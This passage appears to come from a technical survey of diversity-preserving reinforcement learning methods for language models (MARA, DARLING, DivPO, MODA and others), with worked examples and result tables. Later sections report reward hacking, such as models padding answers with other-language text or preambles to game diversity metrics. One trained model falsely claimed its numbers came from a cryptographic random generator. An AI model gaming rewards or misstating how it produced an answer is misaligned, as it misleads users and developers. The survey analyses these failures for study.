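1. Choose a threshold τ. Answers that score τ or more count as good.
2. Among the good answers in the sample, find the one that the reference model considers most likely. This is the anchor, z.
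3. Leave scores below τ alone, and give every good answer y the new score R(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).
4. Train on the new scores with the same KL penalty.

Putting the new score into the formula for the target distribution shows why this works. The weight of a good answer, before division by Z, is

π_ref(y) · exp(R(z)/β) · π_ref(z)/π_ref(y) = π_ref(z) · exp(R(z)/β)

The answer's own reference probability cancels, so every good answer gets the same weight as the anchor. With β = 0.1 and two good metaphors that both score 1, the numbers are:

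| Answer | Probability under π_ref | Ordinary target | New score | MARA target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River (anchor) | 90% | 90% | 1.00 | 50% |
| Glacier | 10% | 10% | 1.22 | 50% |

If the glacier scored only 0.8, its ordinary target would fall to 1.5%. Its MARA target would still be 50% as long as τ was 0.8 or lower, because the anchor's score replaces the glacier's. Differences in quality above the threshold therefore don't affect MARA's targets.

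The method needs no extra model, since a KL penalty already requires the reference probabilities. But the added term and the penalty must stay on the same scale. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's scores. If that were 0.5, the division would double the glacier's addition but not the penalty, and the target would make the glacier nine times as likely as the river. GX-Chen and colleagues avoided this in their chat experiment by using a form of RLOO, which subtracts the average score of the other samples and doesn't divide.

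When the range of the reward is known, the threshold τ can be a constant. For learned reward models, GX-Chen and colleagues set it at an upper percentile of the scores in each batch. Some answers always pass a threshold set this way, even if all of them are weak. Raw scores also differ widely between prompts, so a percentile taken across prompts could select mostly answers to high-scoring prompts. Taking the percentile within each prompt avoids this but requires enough samples. If only the best of five answers passes, that answer is its own anchor and no scores change.

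### What MARA did in experiments

In the simplest language-model test, Qwen2.5-3B had to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random and write the number in a set format. Either number earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. GX-Chen and colleagues ran ordinary training with a range of β values and random seeds, and all but one run collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already favored. In many MARA runs, the model learned the format and gave the two numbers almost equally often.

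Equal rewards should have preserved the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Unless that model almost never wrote one of the numbers, the ordinary runs ended up less varied than their target distribution, so the training process must have contributed to the collapse.

The second test is closer to ordinary chat training. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B as the reward model. They then sampled ten answers to each prompt in a set from NoveltyBench and scored the answers with a different reward model.

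| Model | Training reward | Second reward model | EAD | Embedding distance | Distinct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

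The forward-KL version, which averages the penalty over the reference model's answers instead of the policy's, raised the number of distinct answers from RLOO's 3.88 to 4.62. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.25, so that gain is probably real, but the reverse-KL version's gain of 0.26 could be chance. Every trained model's embedding distance stayed below the starting model's 0.220, and reverse-KL MARA's was the lowest.

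Ordinary training had also reduced variety only slightly here, since RLOO gave just 0.13 fewer distinct answers than the starting model. The setup of Li and colleagues, in which ordinary training removed more than half of the distinct answers, would be a harder test for MARA. The cancellation shown above applies only to reverse KL, so the proof doesn't cover the version that gave the best result. The second reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, is a weak check on quality because it was one of the models that agreed poorly with people in the comparisons by Jiang and colleagues.

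The last test used chemical language models, which generate molecules as strings of characters. With a budget of 10,000 reward evaluations, MARA found an average of 6,834 different molecules above a reward of 0.80 on one task, compared with 6,569 for a standard method. However, MARA's molecules fell into fewer structurally separate groups, 59 compared with 67. On a task restricted to one type of reaction, the differences at this threshold were within the variation between runs.

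MARA can produce more molecules from fewer groups because it equalizes the probabilities of individual strings. Similarly, in text, if 300 wordings of the river metaphor and 30 wordings of the glacier metaphor pass the threshold, the target gives rivers ten times as much probability as glaciers. The "1 or 2" task largely avoids this problem because it has only two valid answers.

### Does maximizing the average score cause collapse?

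MARA changes the target, but the "1 or 2" runs suggest that the path to the target matters too. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the collapse to the practice of maximizing the average score, or expected return. They study a simple policy with one adjustable weight per outcome, where an outcome could be an idea such as the river. With very small training steps and no sampling error, the ratio between the probabilities of outcomes i and j changes at the rate

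d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

Here p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, which is its score minus the policy's average score. Two outcomes with equal scores have equal advantages, but the more likely one has the larger product of p and a, so its lead in probability grows.

Suppose a policy gives the river a probability of 60%, the thief 30% and a weak answer 10%, and their scores are 1, 1 and 0. When training has reduced the weak answer to 0.1%, the equation gives 91% for the river and 9% for the thief. The river was twice as likely as the thief and is now about ten times as likely, although their scores are equal. This calculation doesn't include unlucky samples, which can also break a tie.

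Sinha and colleagues overstate the case when they call such collapse inevitable regardless of exploration, entropy bonus or KL penalty. If every outcome has the same score, all the advantages are zero and the probabilities don't change. When scores differ, the answer that is most likely early on can still lose its lead. If a higher-scoring answer remains once the weak ones are gone, the average score rises above the early leader's score, and the leader's advantage turns negative. A KL penalty also changes the objective, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the new optimum is never a complete collapse, though a small penalty weight β can bring it close to one.

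### Inverse probability scaling

The remedy that Sinha and colleagues propose is to divide each outcome's score by its current probability. The division cancels the factor p in the equation above, so an outcome no longer gains just by being common. An outcome's weight then changes at the rate

r_i − p_i · (sum of all outcomes' scores)

The rate is zero when p_i equals the outcome's share of the total score, so an outcome that scores 2 ends up twice as likely as one that scores 1. The method estimates p from the group of samples. If six of eight answers use the river, two use the glacier and all score 1, each river answer's score becomes 1/0.75 = 1.33 and each glacier answer's becomes 1/0.25 = 4. The group average is 2, so the update makes glacier answers more likely and river answers less likely. With four of each, every score would be 2 and the update would not change the policy.

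Sinha and colleagues tested this on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have several valid solutions, all of which a program can list. They trained Gemma-3 4B Instruct with GRPO, with the scaled version of GRPO, and with FlowRL, a method that aims to match a distribution. All three used a KL penalty. The table shows the share of valid solutions that appeared in samples from each trained model.

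| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| GRPO with inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These gains are much larger than MARA's, though neither project tested the other's method. The 43.9% came from the best of 15 combinations of group size and probability floor (a minimum value for p that keeps the scaled scores from becoming extreme). The other 14 ranged from 17.6% to 42.2%, all above plain GRPO.

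The puzzles also suit the method because a program can tell when two solutions are the same. Sixteen metaphors will usually be 16 different texts, each with a frequency of 1/16, so dividing each score by its frequency changes nothing once GRPO has normalized the scores. To use the method for metaphors, a developer would first have to decide which texts count as the same idea.

### How the other targets differ from MARA's

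*Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) measures how close outcomes are to each other instead of counting exact repeats. The method represents each outcome as a vector, adds up its closeness to every outcome in its group, and divides its score by that total. Closeness depends on a width setting. If the width is very small, every outcome counts as unique and the scores don't change. If it is very large, every score is divided by the same number, which has no effect after normalization. Because the method needs a measure of similarity, it is a step toward rewards that score answers as a set.

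In a navigation task with four equally high reward peaks, GRPO put all its probability on one peak, while the density-aware version put between 24% and 26% on each. The density-aware version had a lower average reward (4.59 against 6.96) because GRPO's endpoints clustered tightly around the top of its one peak. Shekhawat and colleagues also trained language models to rewrite prompts for an image generator, and the images became more varied while still matching the prompts well.

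*FlowRL* (2025) has a different target, even though people often describe it as sampling in proportion to reward. In its basic form the target is

π(y) = exp(κ · R(y)) / Z

A small network learns to predict log Z for each prompt, and training pushes log Z + log π(y) toward κ · R(y), so each answer's target probability is proportional to exp(κ · R(y)). The original paper writes β for κ, but κ works like 1/β in the usual objective. At κ = 1, the target is the preference-matching policy of Xiao and colleagues. At κ = 10, it exaggerates small reward margins as strongly as a KL penalty with β = 0.1 does. The later method *GFlowRL* (2026) uses the same exponential target.

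The next table reuses the river and glacier answers, which have reference probabilities of 90% and 10%. The river answer scores 1, β is 0.1, κ is 10, and both answers pass MARA's threshold.

| Method | Target probability is proportional to | Glacier's share if it scores 1 | Glacier's share if it scores 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary KL-regularized training | π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) | 10% | 1.5% |
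| MARA | The same value for every good answer | 50% | 50% |
| FlowRL, basic form | exp(κ · R(y)) | 50% | 12% |
| Inverse probability scaling | R(y) | 50% | 44% |

Density-aware scaling aims for roughly the same target as inverse probability scaling, but over regions of similar outcomes.

A target proportional to the raw reward needs scores with a meaningful zero, which the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't provide. Two answers that score 1 and 2 get 33% and 67% of the probability. If the developer adds 10 to both scores, the answers get 48% and 52%, although the reward model's predictions are unchanged. Weak answers can also take a large share of the probability if there are many of them. If ten good answers score 1 and a hundred weak ones score 0.1, each group gets half. MARA avoids both problems because adding the same constant to the scores and to τ doesn't change its target, and it keeps the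 ordinary formula for weak answers.

In their conference slides, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that FlowRL outscored GRPO by 10.1 points and PPO by 5.1 points across six mathematics benchmarks, and that its solutions were about twice as diverse as those of the other methods. In contrast, its results on HypoSpace were weak. Rewards there were 0 or 1, so the exponential target had no differences among valid solutions to represent.

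### When the reward model is wrong about a rare answer

All these methods raise the probability of rare answers that score well, so they depend on those scores being right. Reward models are least reliable on rare answers because they were trained on few such texts. Suppose ten good metaphors each have a reference probability of about 10%, and the reward model also gives a passing score to a garbled string whose reference probability is one in a million. If all the scores are equal, the ordinary target leaves the string at one in a million, while MARA's target raises it to 9%, the same as each metaphor. With 90 such strings, MARA's target would put 90% of its probability on garbled text.

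Under the ordinary target with β = 0.1, the string would become as likely as a metaphor only if the reward model scored it 1.15 higher. The KL penalty is partly meant to provide this protection, and MARA removes it for answers above the threshold. GX-Chen and colleagues note that MARA with reverse KL is equivalent to replacing the answer's reference probability with the anchor's, which selectively weakens the penalty for high-scoring answers. *SAGE* (2026) reviews several other ways of weakening the penalty in reasoning tasks and warns that they often lead to reward hacking or less accurate first attempts.

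Training can only reward answers the policy writes, which limits the danger. The WildChat run sampled about 150,000 answers, five for each of 10,000 prompts in each of three epochs. A fault that occurs once in a million answers would probably never have appeared, but one that occurs once in a thousand would have appeared about 150 times even if its rate had stayed the same. If the reward model favors an odd feature, such as triple spaces, and a few answers with that feature pass the threshold, MARA gives them an extra reward for being unusual.

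That extra reward can exceed many real differences in quality. If each token has a probability of about 0.5, a good answer 50 tokens longer than the anchor gains 3.5 points at β = 0.1. Small scoring errors near the threshold τ can also greatly change an answer's probability. Suppose τ is 0.80 and the anchor has a reference probability of 60% and a score of 1. A candle metaphor with a reference probability of 1% is about 490 times less likely than the anchor if it scores 0.79, but equally likely if it scores 0.80.

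The WildChat results show no obvious sign of such exploitation, since both MARA versions scored higher than RLOO with the second reward model. But Skywork developed both reward models, so they may share errors. Sinha and colleagues also warn that preserving diversity can preserve undesirable answers if the reward doesn't penalize them enough.

A developer could limit the risk by requiring a second, unrelated reward model to approve an answer before it counts as good, or by capping the term log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y). With a cap of log 100, no good answer's probability could rise by more than a factor of 100 relative to the anchor's. The garbled string would then be 1,000 times less likely than a metaphor instead of equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues did not test a cap. A developer could also apply the method only to open-ended prompts, as with prompt-aware losses.

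### Do moral questions need a varied target?

FlowRL did no better than methods that maximize reward when Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested it on moral dilemmas in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, a study from Peking University, Microsoft Research and other institutions. They had expected it to do better, and moral dilemmas do seem a natural use for this kind of method, because people can defend different answers. They trained two models on MoReBench, a collection of dilemmas with human-written grading criteria. The judge was a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate GPT-5's verdicts. The table shows the average score over eight answers, on a scale from −1 to 1. The Public part contains everyday dilemmas, and the Theory part contains dilemmas that the model must reason through within a given ethical theory.

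| Method | Public, Qwen2.5-7B | Public, Llama-3.1-8B | Theory, Qwen2.5-7B | Theory, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| PPO | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| GRPO | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| FlowRL | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

DAPO, a modified GRPO that maximizes reward, came first in every column. FlowRL, which matches a distribution, beat GRPO and PPO in every column, so DAPO led GRPO by more than it led FlowRL. Other details of the algorithms therefore seem to have mattered more than whether a method maximized reward or matched a distribution.

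An average score also doesn't measure whether a policy keeps several good answers, which is FlowRL's purpose. A policy that repeats its single best answer can have a higher average than one that gives several good answers, as GRPO did in the navigation task. The results show that a varied target isn't necessary for a high average score on these criteria, but not whether users would benefit from seeing more than one defensible position.

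Zhang and colleagues offer more direct evidence. For each of several questions, they mapped 500 high-scoring answers by meaning. In the six cases they present, answers to mathematics problems formed several clusters, while answers to moral dilemmas gathered around one. Six cases is a small sample, and the mapping technique (t-SNE) can distort distances. The way the answers were scored could also explain the pattern. The judge agreed with GPT-5 on 87% of verdicts for the Public part but only 69% for the Theory part, and criteria that reward covering the same considerations would favor similar answers.

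In one dilemma, a brand offered a fashion blogger career opportunities in exchange for praising a poor dress. Zhang and colleagues compared two answers each from FlowRL, DAPO and REINFORCE++. All six answers discussed the same two options and recommended an honest but constructive review and a private message to the brand. FlowRL's target allows several high-scoring answers, but it can't produce a different position if the policy never writes one or the criteria don't reward it.

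## Scoring answers as a set

MARA can make a rare good text as likely as a common one, but it doesn't check whether the two texts express different ideas. A more direct approach is to reward an answer for differing from the other answers to the same prompt. The reward then depends on the whole set of samples, so a glacier metaphor gets a higher reward when the other answers use river metaphors than when they also use glacier metaphors.

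### Why a score for one answer can't reward variety

When each answer has a fixed score, the policy's average reward is a weighted average of those scores, so no mixture can beat a policy that always gives the top answer.

A mix of two policies can be more varied than either one. The chance that two answers use different metaphors is 0 for a policy that always writes about rivers, 0 for one that always writes about glaciers, and 0.5 for an even mix of the two. If each answer had a fixed score instead, the mix's average score would be the average of the two policies' scores, so two policies that each averaged 0 would produce a mix that also averaged 0.

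*Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2025) defines set reinforcement learning as training on an objective that scores n sampled answers together. The objective must be one whose expected value can't be matched for every policy by a fixed score on single answers. The average quality of the n answers doesn't qualify, because its expected value is the same as that of one answer's quality.

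A KL penalty also depends on the policy's current probabilities, so it can favor a mixture of texts, but those texts may all express the same idea.

### Multiplying quality by difference

Li and colleagues, whose experiments on GRPO's division by the standard deviation appeared earlier, built their method around a learned measure of difference. They call it Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning (DARLING). For each prompt, it takes four steps:

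1. Sample eight answers and score the quality of each with a reward model.
2. Use a classifier to decide, for every pair, whether the two answers mean the same thing.
3. Set each answer's diversity to the share of the other answers that differ from it.
4. Multiply quality by diversity, and subtract the group's average to get the advantage.

The classifier learned from 1,000 pairs of answers judged by people and matched human judgments on 78% of 100 held-out pairs. GPT-4o and o1-mini did worse when prompted to make the same judgments.

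In an example group of four answers, three are river metaphors, each with a quality of 0.8. Each metaphor differs from one of the other three answers, so its diversity is 1/3. The fourth answer differs from all three, so its diversity is 1. The table compares multiplying quality by diversity with adding them.

| Fourth answer | Its quality | Product: each river | Product: fourth answer | Sum: each river | Sum: fourth answer |
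|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glacier metaphor | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 1.13 | 1.80 |
| Irrelevant remark | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 1.13 | 1.20 |

Both rules favor the good glacier metaphor. Adding also favors the irrelevant remark over the rivers, while multiplying does not.

This protection is limited. The fourth answer wins under multiplication whenever its quality exceeds 0.27, a third of the rivers' quality. In a group of eight with seven rivers, its quality only has to exceed 0.11. If all the answers mean the same thing, every product is zero, so differences in quality have no effect. The rule also works only with quality scores that have a meaningful zero. If all four answers scored −1, the glacier would get −1 and the rivers −0.33, so the most distinct answer would rank last.

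Li and colleagues found little difference between adding and multiplying quality and diversity once they had put both on the same scale. Adding gave 5.23 distinct answers on NoveltyBench and a 53.2% win rate on AlpacaEval, while multiplying gave 5.49 and 55.2%. They chose multiplication partly because it needs no weights.

The next table compares DARLING with ordinary GRPO for two sizes of Llama model. EQ-Bench rates creative writing through comparisons judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

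| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | EQ-Bench rating | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
| 8B, GRPO | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
| 8B, DARLING | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |
| 70B, before training | 44.6% | 737 | 2.95 |
| 70B, GRPO | 73.3% | 1261 | 2.31 |
| 70B, DARLING | 80.4% | 1531 | 4.26 |

Part of DARLING's gain comes from dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

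For mathematics, Li and colleagues trained a second classifier to recognize different solution strategies, using labels from Llama-3.3-70B. A checker scored each solution 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was not, so a wrong solution got no reward, however unusual it was. On four sets of competition problems, Qwen3-4B-Base had a first-attempt accuracy of 26.9% when trained with DARLING, compared with 23.4% with GRPO. The share of problems it solved within 128 attempts was 61.0% with DARLING and 53.4% with GRPO. For the 14-billion-parameter version, that share was 70.2% with DARLING and 60.0% with GRPO.

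### Choosing rare winners and common losers

DPO trains on pairs of answers, so a developer can encourage variety by choosing which answers to pair. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called DivPO. It sets a distance, ρ, as a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest scores. Answers within that distance of the highest score can be winners, and those within that distance of the lowest can be losers. DivPO then pairs the most unusual eligible winner with the most ordinary eligible loser.

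Suppose the river scores 10, the thief 9, the glacier 8, "Time is long" 2 and a garbled line 0. Ordinary DPO would pair the river with the garbled line. With ρ at 30%, the three metaphors are eligible winners and the other two answers are eligible losers. If the glacier is the rarest metaphor and "Time is long" is more common than the garbled line, DivPO picks the glacier as the winner and "Time is long" as the loser.

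The garbled line is then never the rejected answer, so training on this pair does not discourage it. Lanchantin and colleagues had a related problem in their first experiment and added ordinary pairs of valid and invalid answers to limit the loss of quality.

Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random person's first name, birthplace and occupation. Before training, the model chose the name "Astrid" more than 10% of the time. Over 10,000 outputs, they divided the number of different values for each attribute by the number of valid outputs. The average across the three attributes was 24% before training, 9% after training with DPO on fresh samples, and 54% after training with DivPO. Both trained models wrote valid outputs more than 99% of the time.

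They next asked for five keywords for a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, DivPO's keywords were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's and scored 6.4% lower with a reward model called ArmoRM. When an untrained Llama wrote full stories from the keywords, a higher ρ again gave more variety and lower scores:

| Source of keywords | Different words in 16 stories | ArmoRM score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 766 | 0.161 |
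| DPO | 708 | 0.164 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.163 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.160 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.153 |

### Dividing a reward by similarity

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DRA-GRPO*, divide each answer's reward by its total similarity to the group, including its similarity of 1 to itself. Density-aware reward scaling uses the same kind of division, but DRA-GRPO calculates the similarities from text embeddings. Like inverse probability scaling, the method is meant to keep common answers from gaining just because they are common.

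If the three river metaphors were identical and had a similarity of 0 to the glacier metaphor, each river's reward would be divided by 3 and the glacier's by 1. Real embeddings separate ideas less sharply. With a similarity of 0.7 between the river and glacier metaphors, the divisors are 3.7 and 3.1, so equal rewards of 0.8 become 0.22 and 0.26. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges this small gap and gives the glacier an advantage of 1.73 and each river −0.58, the same as with a similarity of 0.

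Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 7,000 mathematics problems. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 54.8% to 56.7% with GRPO and from 56.0% to 58.2% with Dr. GRPO, the variant without the division. On a newer 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the gains were 0.9 and 0.8 percentage points.

These gains are small in absolute terms. The 1.9-point gain over GRPO comes almost entirely from two more correct answers in a 30-problem competition and one more in a 40-problem competition. However, the method adds only about 6% to training time.

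### Giving the whole set one reward

DARLING and DRA-GRPO compare an answer with its group but still give each answer its own reward. Hamid and colleagues give every answer in a set the same reward, the set's average quality multiplied by its diversity. They call this a polychromic objective. In their experiments, diversity is the share of distinct answers, or 0 if all the answers are alike. For sets of four answers that each succeed (1) or fail (0), the rewards are:

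| Set | Average quality | Diversity | Reward for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four successful rivers | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Three successful rivers, one successful glacier | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Four different ideas, one of them a failure | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

A failed attempt can therefore earn a high reward for adding variety. This is deliberate, since an unusual strategy may need several attempts before it works. The method draws eight attempts, forms several sets of four from them, and makes an attempt more likely if the sets that include it tend to score better than the other sets.

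For a simplified one-step task, Hamid and colleagues prove that once a successful action becomes likely enough, the objective stops pushing the policy further toward it. Most of their experiments used small networks that navigate grid worlds, not language models. In a task where the agent had to go to a named object, their method succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 46% for standard PPO and 73% for the best alternative, a simpler algorithm with an exploration bonus. In a task that required naming triangles in a graph, their method found more distinct triangles than PPO, but slightly fewer of its answers were valid.

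*Poly-EPO* (2026) applies this objective to language-model reasoning. The paper contrasts the objective with training for at least one success in k attempts, under which a wrong answer would always receive a negative signal. *SetPO* (2026) also scores a batch of reasoning attempts as a whole.

### Varying answers only on request

All these methods change what the model does by default. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) instead trains the model to vary its answers when the prompt assigns it a role. Its method, MODA, uses six copies of each training prompt, each with a different role instruction such as "You are role 1", and the model writes one answer for each role. The role numbers have no preset meaning. After training, a developer can include the roles to get varied answers or omit them to get one ordinary answer.

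Each answer's diversity reward is the distance between its embedding and the nearest embedding among the other five answers. If two identical answers mention a glacier and the other four mention rivers, both glacier answers get zero. Using the average distance would still reward them for differing from the river answers.

An answer gets this reward only if its quality passes a threshold, which MODA sets separately for each prompt by scoring five answers from the original model:

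threshold = lowest score + α · (highest score − average score)

If the scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 2, so the gate excludes clearly weak answers but admits some below-average ones. MODA also rewards quality directly and penalizes excessive length, switching languages and formatting faults.

*Forty Shades of Blue* trained Qwen3-8B with MODA and reran two of the other methods for comparison. The table shows the results with the model's written reasoning switched off. MODA used roles for the diversity test but not for the accuracy tests.

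| Training | Embedding distance, open-ended prompts | GSM8K accuracy | Average of seven ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.132 | 84.5% | 62.9% |
| DARLING, its original prompts | 0.185 | 77.9% | 62.7% |
| DARLING, MODA's prompts | 0.203 | 63.5% | 57.9% |
| DivPO | 0.274 | 80.5% | 66.2% |
| MODA | 0.482 | 86.7% | 73.2% |

Most of MODA's gain in average ability came from two multiple-choice tests. When the task was to propose new research ideas based on earlier papers, its embedding distance rose only from 0.155 to 0.176.

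The roles seem to matter less than the gated reward. In shorter ablation runs, training with a single role gave a distance of 0.239, compared with 0.257 for six roles. Adding roles to the prompts of the untrained model gave only 0.145.

### Choices a developer has to make

The definition of "different" determines what the policy learns to vary. Word counts and embeddings have the same weaknesses whether they are used as rewards or as measures. A classifier trained on human judgments comes closest to what readers would call different, but it needs labels for each kind of task. Li and colleagues had to train a new one for mathematics.

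An idea can be rewarded only if it appears among the sampled answers, so the number of samples matters. An idea with a probability of 5% appears in 19% of groups of four, 34% of groups of eight and 99% of groups of a hundred. Lanchantin and colleagues could draw 100 answers per prompt for their keyword task because they collected the data once, before training. The reinforcement learning methods need new samples at every step, and they used six or eight answers per prompt. Larger groups also need more comparisons if every pair is compared, with 28 for eight answers and 4,950 for a hundred.

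Some prompts should be exempt from the diversity reward. Suppose three of four answers to a question about New Zealand's capital are Wellington, each with a quality score of 0.8, and the fourth is Auckland, with a score of 0.3. Multiplying quality by diversity gives each Wellington answer 0.27 and the Auckland answer 0.30, so training favors the wrong city. A checker that scores wrong answers 0 prevents this. Without a checker, a developer can apply the diversity reward only to prompts labeled as open-ended. MODA postpones this choice until the model is in use, but its training applies the diversity reward to all prompts, including the 80% that come from a general instruction dataset.

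Quality needs its own protection, and the ablations in *Forty Shades of Blue* show how much a gate can matter:

| Reward | Accuracy without roles | Accuracy with roles | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Quality + diversity, weight 1, no gate | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Quality + diversity, weight 10, no gate | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| MODA, weight 100 with gate | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 |

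Without the gate, a weight of 10 almost destroyed accuracy when the prompts included roles. Li and colleagues got good results by adding the two rewards, but they first put both on the same scale.

### How diversity rewards fail

A model can score well on a diversity measure by varying its answers in ways that no user wants. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing their classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appear in no other answer. On math problems, the model learned to follow its final answer with text in other languages or reflections on the problem's difficulty. Its first-attempt accuracy was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for GRPO with no diversity reward.

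The learned classifier reduces this problem but may not remove it. One test prompt asked for a single store that sells leather wallets, with no explanation. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" four times. After DARLING, the four answers named three brands, and each included an explanation despite the instruction. Li and colleagues count the two answers that name the same brand as meaningfully distinct because their reasons differ. When asked to pick a number, the original model chose 53 four times. The trained model chose 53, 73, 67 and 53, but three of the answers included the false claim that the number came from a cryptographically strong random number generator.

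Embedding measures can also reward superficial differences. To illustrate different reasoning, Chen and colleagues show two correct solutions that differ largely in presentation. One reads like thinking aloud, while the other sets out its notation and checks the result. With MODA, one model mixed languages so often that the team had to raise the penalty for it. The model also learned to open answers with needless preambles, and its quality score on NoveltyBench fell from 4.14 to 2.70. Removing the preambles raised the score to 3.30.

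The evidence on questions with one right answer is mixed. Li and colleagues found higher accuracy in mathematics, where a checker supplied the quality score. In the *Forty Shades of Blue* reruns, DARLING and DivPO both lowered accuracy on GSM8K. Those DARLING runs used general prompts, which could explain the difference, and the team was testing competitors to its own method. With the model's written reasoning switched on, MODA also lowered GSM8K accuracy, from 90.3% to 83.9%, even without roles.

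That setting also produced MODA's largest gain in diversity, from 0.136 to 0.909. A distance of 0.909 means an average similarity of about 0.09 between answers to the same prompt. Jiang and colleagues found similarities of 0.1 to 0.2 between randomly paired answers, so some of MODA's answers may have drifted from the question. The comparison is rough because the embedding models may differ, but quality on NoveltyBench also fell, from 4.90 to 3.39. The study gives no quality score for the open-ended chat prompts and instead reports accuracy on the seven ability tests.

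Evaluating a policy with the measure used to train it can hide all these faults. DARLING's training classifier and the classifier that counts distinct answers on NoveltyBench were trained on the same human annotations, so they may make the same mistakes. The EQ-Bench ratings are a more independent check, and DARLING did best there on originality and avoiding clichés. Lanchantin and colleagues used ArmoRM both to select their keyword pairs and to grade the results. *Forty Shades of Blue* adds a separately trained classifier to its embedding measures. With that classifier, MODA's measured diversity on open-ended prompts rose from 0.400 to 0.472, so the gain also appears outside the measure used in training. But the classifier also takes sentence embeddings as input, and another model produced its labels.

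All the creative-writing quality scores cited here come from reward models or language-model judges. A stricter test would have human readers group the answers by idea, reject the bad ones, and count the ideas that remain. Unlike an embedding or a classifier, readers could also mark a changed preamble or an invented random number generator as no improvement.
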